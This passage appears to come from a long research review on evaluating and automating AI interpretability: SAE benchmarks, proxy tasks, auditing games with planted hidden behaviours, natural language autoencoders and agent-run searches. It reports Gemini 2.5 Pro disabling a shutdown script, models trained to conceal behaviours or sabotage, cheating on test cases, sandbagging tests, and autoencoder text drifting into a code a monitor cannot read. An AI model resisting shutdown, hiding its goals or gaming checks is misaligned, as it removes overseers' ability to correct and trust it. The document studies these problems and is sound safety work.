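These results don't establish that Matryoshka SAEs are the best choice in general. Their advantage at removing bias disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and Chanin's check with synthetic data has since cast doubt on the bias-removal test. Sparse probing barely distinguished the SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found a similar measure noisy even with 61 datasets. That is a reason to be careful about relying on 25 tasks.

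SAEBench is also only partly a test of usefulness. Removing dangerous knowledge is a practical goal, but sparse probing and absorption are diagnostic tests. On several tasks, methods that don't use SAEs did better than every SAE tested, so SAEBench can identify the best SAE for a task even when another method would be more useful.

An agent would also need a way to combine eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues argue against a single total, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. The agent could instead improve one practical score without letting any of the others fall below a set level, but somebody would still have to choose the score and the levels.

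### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team went further, explaining that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge its work by "proxy tasks". These are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

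The team's own experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction, but found it hard to tell what a smaller error meant for anyone using one. It learned much more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team reduced its work on SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

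Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a simple contrast between prompts, and SAEs didn't provide a better one.

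This is good evidence that white-box methods can be useful, because it is hard to write tests realistic enough to fool a model that is good at spotting them. But the correct answer wasn't known in advance, and subtracting the direction might have made the model misbehave when it otherwise never would have. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

In another case, black-box methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by having to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so the team didn't use any white-box methods. It recommends starting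 with simple approaches and developing new methods only when those fail.

Proxy tasks can also test an explanation. Researchers supervised by the team noticed that a reasoning model differed from the ordinary model it came from mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack and correct itself but couldn't identify when to do so. To test this, they generated the text with the ordinary model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would have been surprising if the explanation were wrong.

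The team is wary of optimising too hard for any proxy task. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. So the team says a proxy task is "not some benchmark to blindly optimise" and wants researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without serving the goal. Barez and colleagues also list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

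This caution matters for automation because DeepMind's approach relies on researchers to notice when a task has stopped being a good proxy and replace it. In Pfau's approach, agents raise the score over many rounds, so researchers have to use that judgement beforehand, when they choose the tasks. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for confirming a finding but not very helpful while looking for one. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why, since an agent rewarded for raising the rate of misalignment could have succeeded by finding a direction that makes the model misbehave. So DeepMind's experience supports testing methods on tasks, but it isn't evidence that those tasks would be safe targets for agents. Critics, including one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, have a different worry, that choosing research this way discourages fundamental discoveries.

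### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Planting a behaviour in a model gives evaluators a known answer to a question that matters for safety. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can test an agent on the same game repeatedly by starting a fresh copy each time.

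Later in 2025, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the game to an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A third wrote tests for particular behaviours, and Bricken and colleagues reported that 88% of these tests measured what they were supposed to. This is encouraging evidence that agents could build evaluators, although testing for a named behaviour is much simpler than testing an interpretability method.

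It is hard to tell from one model whether a tool is good in general or just suits that model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. One copy defends the dignity of inanimate objects, one subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on chats that demonstrated it or on synthetic documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so they were trained not to, using one of two methods. One used only examples of the model hiding the behaviour. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples to avoid, and it worked better. With 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

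The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most versions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. These were some of the results over all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
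|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answers begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. An evaluator that used chat as its baseline would show a gain of almost seven points. But the best black-box tool, text completion with a helper, reached 86.6% on the same models, about 40 points above the white-box average. On models with KTO training, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than no extra tool.

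This comparison didn't quite hold computation equal. The 25,000-token limit applied to what the auditor wrote, not to the computation its tools used, and the helper model generated and tried many prompts. Even so, a developer looking for a hidden behaviour in one of these models would have been better off with the black-box tools.

### When the agent is the weak point

A method can score low in an audit even when it finds useful evidence. In AuditBench, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool found a good clue, features related to the format of competitive programming problems. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating.

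Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool. When it had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of the investigations. Other times the tool distracted the auditor. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

A white-box tool could help a lot when the auditor followed up a clue properly. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the copies easiest to audit, the auditor identified this behaviour in one of 16 investigations with chat alone and eight of 16 with the SAE tool, which pointed to features about AI governance. But activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the black-box tools with a helper led to 15.

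These scores, like Pfau's reward, therefore measure a method as used by a particular agent. A method that finds the right evidence could score lower than one that presents weaker evidence more clearly. That is fair for choosing which tool to give this agent now, but less fair to a method that a better agent could use. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already far from the strongest model available when they published the results in February. Researchers could rerun the same audits with each new agent before rejecting a method.

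The list of 14 behaviours is now public, so an agent that had memorised it could pick its ten guesses from the list at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. That is a higher success rate than any tool achieved. Testing future agents as auditors would require new behaviours or fewer guesses.

### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

The AuditBench results depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviours. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Text completion probably worked so well on models trained on documents because it prompts them to produce the kind of text they had learned from. If a behaviour arose in ordinary training, there might be no such documents to reproduce.

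Planted behaviours may also be easier for white-box methods to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that emerged gradually might be more spread out. The test may therefore have favoured white-box tools, which makes their weak results more worrying. But a model trained not to confess may be harder to audit than one whose unwanted behaviour nobody has tried to conceal.

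Researchers who plant a behaviour usually still have a clean copy of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, applied activation oracles and another white-box tool both to the activations of a model with a planted behaviour and to the difference between those activations and the original model's. A developer may have no clean copy to compare with if the behaviour developed early in training. A 2026 LessWrong post reported that activation oracles did significantly worse when their own base model shared the planted behaviour.

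The original auditing game was unrealistic in another way. The DeepMind team points out that the investigators received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search could solve the game. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread report that natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, have since helped agents with this audit even without the training data.

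Some of these problems have practical solutions. In a 2026 auditing game, Anthropic used three models it had trained to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, and two harmless ones. The sabotaging models generally misbehaved only when Anthropic was using them internally, so an auditor couldn't rely on ordinary conversations to expose them. The harmless models make it possible to count false alarms, which isn't possible with AuditBench because every model in it has something to find. But Anthropic didn't train the sabotaging models to evade the audit, so catching them doesn't show that an audit would catch a model that tried to evade it.

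### Testing tools on behaviours nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary language models instead of planting it. An agent then investigates the cause by editing the prompt. Suppose a model recommends an expensive laptop to a student who asked for a cheap one. The agent might remove a sentence in which the student mentions studying film, collect 30 responses to each version of the prompt, and see whether the recommendation changes, which doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model.

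These results can serve as an answer key. A second agent reads the original transcript and predicts which edits would change the model's behaviour. Some copies of the agent also get a tool that reads the model's activations (an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder). If the tools provide information about why the model behaved as it did, the agents that have them should make better predictions. This test is close to the definition of usefulness because it compares them with an agent that reads the same transcript without looking inside the model.

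None of the tools helped. In the main set-up, an agent could call its tool up to five times before answering. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and how much each call returned, using Claude Opus 4.8 to make predictions about Gemma-3-27B-IT. The change in AUROC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. An improvement of 0.004 would mean ranking about four more pairs of edits correctly out of 1,000.

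To test whether the agents had simply looked in the wrong places, as in AuditBench, Karvonen and colleagues used short transcripts and gave the agent the natural language autoencoder's description of every token at once, so it didn't have to choose among them. That didn't help either. Training the activation oracles on more data made no difference on a smaller model. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had also found it hard to make large gains in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their four changes to the training made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

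Natural language autoencoders helped agents find a planted goal but not predict the effects of editing prompts. Success on planted behaviours may not transfer to natural ones, or the difference between the tasks may explain the results. The transcript may already contain most of what an agent needs to predict the effect of an edit, whereas a hidden goal might never appear there. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant a cause for some behaviour in a model, then ask agents to predict the effects of prompt edits on both that model and an ordinary one.

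CHIVE's answers also cover only what prompt edits can reveal. If a model behaved well in every version of a prompt because it recognised all of them as tests, the experiments would correctly show that the edits made no difference, and an agent that predicted this would get full marks even if it hadn't discovered why.

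## General measures of how good an explanation is

Rewards built from chosen tasks are only as good as the tasks chosen. The component-swap score needs no tasks but applies only to groups of attention heads. Some researchers hope to replace both with a single objective that could score any explanation of any network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on this for years. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that anyone with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one could treat finding explanations as a search problem with an easily computed objective. An agent could then do interpretability research by working to improve that objective, much as it works to improve a small language model's validation score.

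The main proposals score an explanation higher if it is short, if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation it describes, or if it predicts the results of experiments.

### Counting the bits an explanation saves

The description length of some data is the number of bits in a message from which someone could recover the data. The message states a pattern and then lists whatever the pattern doesn't predict. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes about 1,000 bits. If every flip came up heads, a few bits would be enough. An invented pattern doesn't help, because stating it takes at least as many bits as using it saves.

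ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies a similar idea to networks:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is given the explanation, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has two halves that read the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines them. Someone who tries all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs will find that the circuit always outputs TRUE. These are successive attempts to explain why:

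| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit per input. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits over 256 inputs. The last line completes the explanation by adding that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

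The NOT pattern adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. An agent that kept only clear improvements might have discarded it, even though the full explanation depends on it. So even a good measure can be hard to optimize one step at a time.

Unlike SAE reconstruction error, surprise accounting also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying its negation, which meant making 23 two-way choices. The best explanation comes to 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a shorter one.

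The goal is to explain why this particular circuit always gives TRUE, so the measure needs rules for deriving a behaviour from a network's structure. Compressing the 256 outputs would be easier, since "always TRUE" is a very short description, but that description doesn't mention the gates.

A strict proof would provide such rules, but ARC doesn't think proofs will work for large networks. A proof has to cover the worst case for every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. A heuristic explanation likewise gives a best guess rather than a guarantee, and the guess can change if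 someone finds more structure.

### Competing with sampling

ARC's more recent work tests explanations by what they can be used to estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to use an explanation to estimate a function's average output at least as efficiently as by running the function on random inputs. If the function is a network followed by a detector for catastrophic outputs, that average is the probability of a catastrophe.

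Calculating a neuron's average output from a formula could take less computation than estimating it by sampling. Suppose a neuron outputs max(z, 0), where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 3,400 samples.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends this to simple networks with several layers and random weights. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input. It starts from normal distributions and corrects for the simplest departures from them. For a network with n neurons per layer and an error of about ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. ARC's algorithm needs about n/ε², so its advantage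 grows with the width of the network.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer in practice because ARC hadn't optimized the code. It did particularly well on rare events. An event with a probability of one in 100 million would probably not occur in a million random runs, but with the same amount of computation, the algorithm could sometimes estimate that probability to within 30%.

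This makes a good evaluator because a very long sampling run gives the correct answer, so nobody has to judge the explanation. ARC has since made the problem a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes.

However, a network with random weights has no learned mechanism to explain. In a trained network, a few complicated departures from normal distributions can matter a lot, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC suspects that some kind of "advice", updated at every step of training, could identify them. It compares the whole project to a proof by induction in which it has completed part of the base case and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

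The theory also lacks an agreed way to count bits in a trained network. In the toy circuit, choosing between AND and OR takes one bit because ARC made them equally likely. Nobody has a similar list of everything an attention head might have done instead. An agent that could choose the language for its explanations could game the measure by defining one symbol to mean "the mechanism I have just proposed" and then stating the mechanism in very few bits. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and plans to spend six months pushing it forward.

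### Rebuilding an activation from words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, already work on large language models. They resemble SAEs, but they represent an activation as an English description instead of a list of active features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained each autoencoder as a pair of models. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

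The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning strengthens those that led to the closest reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to get closer from the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

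If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The evaluated autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't directly reward a description for being true or useful, but the descriptions became more informative as it rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five kinds of information they knew the activations should contain, such as traits of the user that the text implied. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that read the original text would probably also do well on all five tests, so the results are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that they are useful.

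Editing the descriptions gave stronger evidence. In one experiment, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random change did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the effect probably came from changing how the model represented the reward.

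Other qualities of the descriptions didn't improve during training. They contained many false claims about the text, at a roughly constant rate, and the writing got worse. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy for checking individual claims. An agent that raised the FVE further might therefore make the descriptions more informative overall without making their individual claims more trustworthy.

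Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the auditing game with a hidden objective, agents with an autoencoder found the underlying motivation 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. The autoencoder helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a single cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the habits. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described specific habits but not the motivation behind them.

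The verbaliser in this audit started as a copy of the misaligned model, so information about the motivation may already have been in its weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the verbaliser's words came from the activation.

Later work has tried to separate the two. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on ordinary models to copies of those models that were later trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14–27% of positions. The verbalisers couldn't have learned the secret in their own training, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

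In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between such a copy's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the copies. This is better evidence because subtracting the original model's activations should remove much of what the text alone contributes.

### What stops the text from becoming a private code

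The reconstruction score doesn't require words to have their usual meanings. If the verbaliser always wrote "teapot" for legal Latin, the reconstructor could learn to decode "teapot" as legal Latin. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now prevent this mainly by choosing a good starting point. Before reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of texts, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style.

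To look for a code, they shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French, then tried to reconstruct the activation. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the descriptions had used a code that relied on particular words or their order, the FVE should have fallen much more.

These tests can't detect a code based on meaning. Suppose a verbaliser claims that a text mentions King Jungjong whenever the activation represents Korean history, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn that the king stands for Korean history, and translating the explanation won't remove the false claim. Something like this may already be happening. Deleting false claims related to the text's subject damaged reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that some false claims carry useful information.

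Penalising claims that contradict the text would help, but the verbaliser could become accurate about the text while still inventing claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably turn the descriptions into a code, which is a serious problem for a score that agents are supposed to raise.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) approaches the issue through emergent communication, the study of languages that AI systems develop when training rewards them for communicating successfully. It notes that developers validate the released autoencoders with the same quantity they optimize in training. An independent test is needed to show whether a higher FVE still means a better explanation.

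Even a description in honest English might identify an activation without explaining it, a distinction made in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). The reconstructor contains the model's own early layers, so a description that resembles the original text can lead it to compute a similar activation. The description can then score well without covering what the later layers do with that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal the algorithms a model uses.

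### Predicting the results of experiments

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, proposes a measure based on experiments that a computer can run. Its plan *Foundation Models for Oversight*, which Jacob Steinhardt published in July 2026, describes an assistant that would answer questions about another model, the subject. The assistant would learn from programs that change the subject's prompt, activations or weights and measure what happens. During training, it would see a program's code and some of its outputs, and predict the rest. Running the program gives the correct answer, so Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'".

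The plan calls for about 100,000 programs, based on experiments in published machine learning papers, each with about 10,000 inputs. That would produce a billion examples and about a trillion tokens. A program doesn't have to reproduce the paper's experiment correctly, because the assistant learns what the program itself does when it runs.

One example looks for sandbagging:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as coding tasks of moderate difficulty.
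2. The subject attempts each task twice, once with "[SAFETY EVAL]" at the start of the prompt and once without.
3. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points higher without the label, and then outputs the description of the tasks.

The description comes last so that the assistant has to predict it from the result. Once the assistant is trained, a user can tell it that the gap is above 1.5 and ask which kinds of tasks were probably involved. The user can then check its suggestions by running the program on them.

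The program's output is correct by definition, but somebody still has to decide whether the program answers the question. A subject that recognises tests without a label might sandbag both with and without it, leaving no gap, so it wouldn't appear to be sandbagging. Another might respond to the label by giving shorter, more careful answers, which Qwen could rate as less skilled, making it appear to be sandbagging.

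The number of tasks matters too. Suppose the difference between the two ratings for a task varies with a standard deviation of 3, even when the subject isn't sandbagging. The average over 20 tasks then has a standard error of 3/√20, or 0.67, and will exceed 1.5 by chance about 1.3% of the time. If 10 out of 10,000 task descriptions cause sandbagging, about 130 others will average above 1.5 by chance. An assistant that had learned to predict the program perfectly would mostly suggest these false alarms. No amount of training on the 20-task version would fix this, but using 80 tasks would almost eliminate the false alarms.

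The judge introduces another problem. While the assistant is only learning to predict Qwen's ratings, it can't influence them. Later, the plan uses reinforcement learning to have the assistant search for prompts and answers that show rare behaviours. It could then look for answers that fool the judge. The reward for a proposed prompt x and answer y is the average of

log p₀(x) + log p_S(y | x) − log q(x, y) + λ × (judge's score)

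where p₀ measures how natural the prompt is, p_S is the probability that the subject gives that answer, q is the distribution from which the assistant draws its proposals, and λ sets the judge's importance. The term with q rewards variety.

Steinhardt illustrates this with an imagined search for prompts that make a model switch languages, with λ set to 5. Between the first and third attempts, the judge's score rises from 0.09 to 0.66, which adds only 2.85 to the reward. More natural prompts add 16.9, and answers the subject is more likely to give add 8.6. So text that the judge wrongly scores highly could be worth proposing if it looks ordinary, but probably not if it looks strange. The search submits its final answer to a more expensive judge, which should catch some of these cases.

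Transluce had carried out only part of this plan by September. In his talk *Oversight Foundation Models* that month, Steinhardt (2026) presented initial results, which included training assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and measuring how performance on hard tasks, such as eliciting a particular behaviour, improves with scale. The original staged plan called for a much smaller model, with roughly 100 billion parameters. But the plan also requires training on a broad range of experiments to improve performance on unfamiliar ones, and the finished assistant would have to turn questions in plain English into suitable programs. The claim that the objective is general depends more on those steps than on model size.

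### Generality, cost and gaming

| Measure | What it can score | Main cost | How a high score could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise accounting | In principle, any explanation of any behaviour | Unfinished theory, and a difficult search for explanations | The agent chooses a language that makes its explanation look short |
| Reconstruction from words | A description of one activation | Training two language models, then writing about 500 tokens per activation | The words become a code, or false claims help the reconstruction |
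| Predicting program outputs | Any claim that a program can test | Up to a billion experiments on each subject | The program misses the question, or the assistant fools the judge |

Surprise accounting is the most general measure, but it has no working version for trained language models. Reconstruction is available now, and its compute requirements can be low enough for research. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Using an autoencoder on everything is less practical, since describing every activation at one layer in a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about five million tokens.

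Transluce's approach could take much more compute, because the assistant needs experiments on the particular model it will oversee. The sandbagging program alone calls the subject 40 times for each set of tasks. However, a person can read the program and object to it, whereas they might not notice a change in the meaning of an autoencoder's words.

Its programs also come from published papers, so they probably overrepresent what researchers already know how to measure. An agent would find it much harder to specialise in a few tasks with a hundred thousand programs than with a list of 25, but someone would still have to choose the programs.

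These measures would be safer for agents to use if researchers optimized one and checked the results with another. For example, an agent could try to raise an autoencoder's FVE while hidden experiments tested whether the autoencoder's descriptions helped predict what the model would do. CHIVE's prompt-editing experiments already provide a test like this, and today's autoencoders didn't help in them.

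## What agents have done when given a score to raise

If the main thing agents lack is a good score to raise, they should do well wherever they have one. Several groups have tested this in interpretability and neighbouring fields. The scores usually went up, but it took further tests to find out how much of each gain was real.

### Two days on SynthSAEBench

In March 2026, Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark whose features are known, and left it running overnight. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a loop that kept restarting the agent with the same instruction file. Each time, the agent came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added ideas to the file or removed them.

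The best SAE until then had an F1 score of 0.88. By morning the agent had reached 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, matching probes trained with the correct labels. The average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced these gains:

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active features and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that the agent tried unprompted |
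| Stop the middle levels of a Matryoshka SAE from adjusting the smaller ones | An option in the code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Correct the choice of active features once (LISTA) | The agent, from a 2010 paper |
| Give more weight to badly reconstructed samples | The agent, from a paper about rare concepts |
| Sort features by how often they fire | Chanin |

The agent therefore contributed two ideas of its own, and Chanin describes the one about badly reconstructed samples as a very minor improvement.

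LISTA was the more interesting one. An SAE normally chooses its active features in one pass, by scoring every feature and keeping the highest few. This can go wrong when directions overlap, because a feature that is present also raises its neighbours' scores. The agent added a second pass:

- p₁ = E(h − b) + c, and keeping the highest scores gives z₁
- p₂ = p₁ + 0.3 E(h − b − Dz₁), and keeping the highest scores gives z₂

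Here h is the list of activations, E holds the encoder's weights, D is the dictionary, and b and c are constants. The second bracket contains what the first pass did not reconstruct.

Suppose features A and C are present with strengths 4 and 1.8, B is absent, and the SAE can keep two features. B's direction has a similarity of 0.5 to A's, and C is perpendicular to both. If the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary and the constants are zero, the first scores are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1.8 for C, so the SAE wrongly keeps B instead of C. The second pass changes the scores to 3.7, 1.4 and 2.34, so the SAE correctly keeps A and C.

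*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a standard SAE has the same form as one-layer LISTA, so trying an extra step was sensible. Chanin had never heard of LISTA, although a commenter pointed out that interpretability researchers were already using similar algorithms in 2024. The agent found an old idea, adapted it and tested it without help.

The SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations but tracked the true features less well when they used more than three steps or learned the correction size in training. Without the true features, an agent that could see only reconstruction error would have kept those changes.

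Having a score to raise didn't prevent every mistake. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing an idea, and the agent confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. A false negative like this can remove a good idea from the search, and because it doesn't raise the score, nobody looking only at the winning SAE would notice it. The agent also kept building on whatever had worked first and needed prompting to try something different.

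### Whether the improved SAEs work on language models

When the post appeared, Chanin hadn't shown that the changes helped on real language models. LISTA with a correction of 0.3, the best value on SynthSAEBench, seemed to break on real models, and any effect of smaller corrections was hard to separate from noise. Chanin considered some of the other changes, such as sorting features by frequency, almost certain to help, but proving it would have required training many more SAEs.

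The problem was partly cost. Experiments on SynthSAEBench are quick and cheap, but properly testing a single change with SAEBench can cost more than $1,000. SAEBench's tests also disagreed, with one score going up while another went down. Chanin mentions two such tests and later used synthetic data to cast doubt on one of them, the test of bias removal. So conflicting results on SAEBench may be due as much to the tests as to the SAEs.

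Another researcher had given a group of Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier and described the result in the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. Those agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which drops any active feature whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. It removes about a third of the active features. The researcher hadn't followed up with a test on real models either, even though the method needs no new training and should be much easier to check.

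### Evolving probes for Gemini

A project at Google DeepMind better separated the score it optimized from the final test. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that read Gemini's activations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They designed some probes by hand and others with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the best versions so far as examples.

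AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which learns which parts of a prompt to weight most heavily, and tried about 2,500 designs. These were the results on test data that differed from the data used for training and selection:

| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% |
| Early evolved probe | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% |
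| Final evolved probe | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% |
| Probe selected from the human designs | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% |

The search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible probe performance. Its final design did about as well overall as the one the researchers selected from their own designs. The result is useful for a practical problem, and reaching it required no theory of how Gemini represents an attack.

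The jailbreak column is less encouraging, because both evolved probes missed far more jailbreaks than the attention probe did. Kramár and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the score that AlphaEvolve optimized, so anyone who saw only that score would not have seen the difference. Part of the difference may come from where each probe's alarm threshold happened to fall.

The test gains were also smaller than the gains in the search's scores. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting points happened to score well. They responded by training each design several times.

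In a related search for jailbreak prompts, AlphaEvolve sometimes found prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues corrected the scoring and said that such surprising failures were common. They usually ran a small search, checked measures that the search wasn't optimizing, fixed the scoring and then ran a larger search. People still had to do a lot of work on the evaluator after the search began.

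### How much the best of many variants gains by luck

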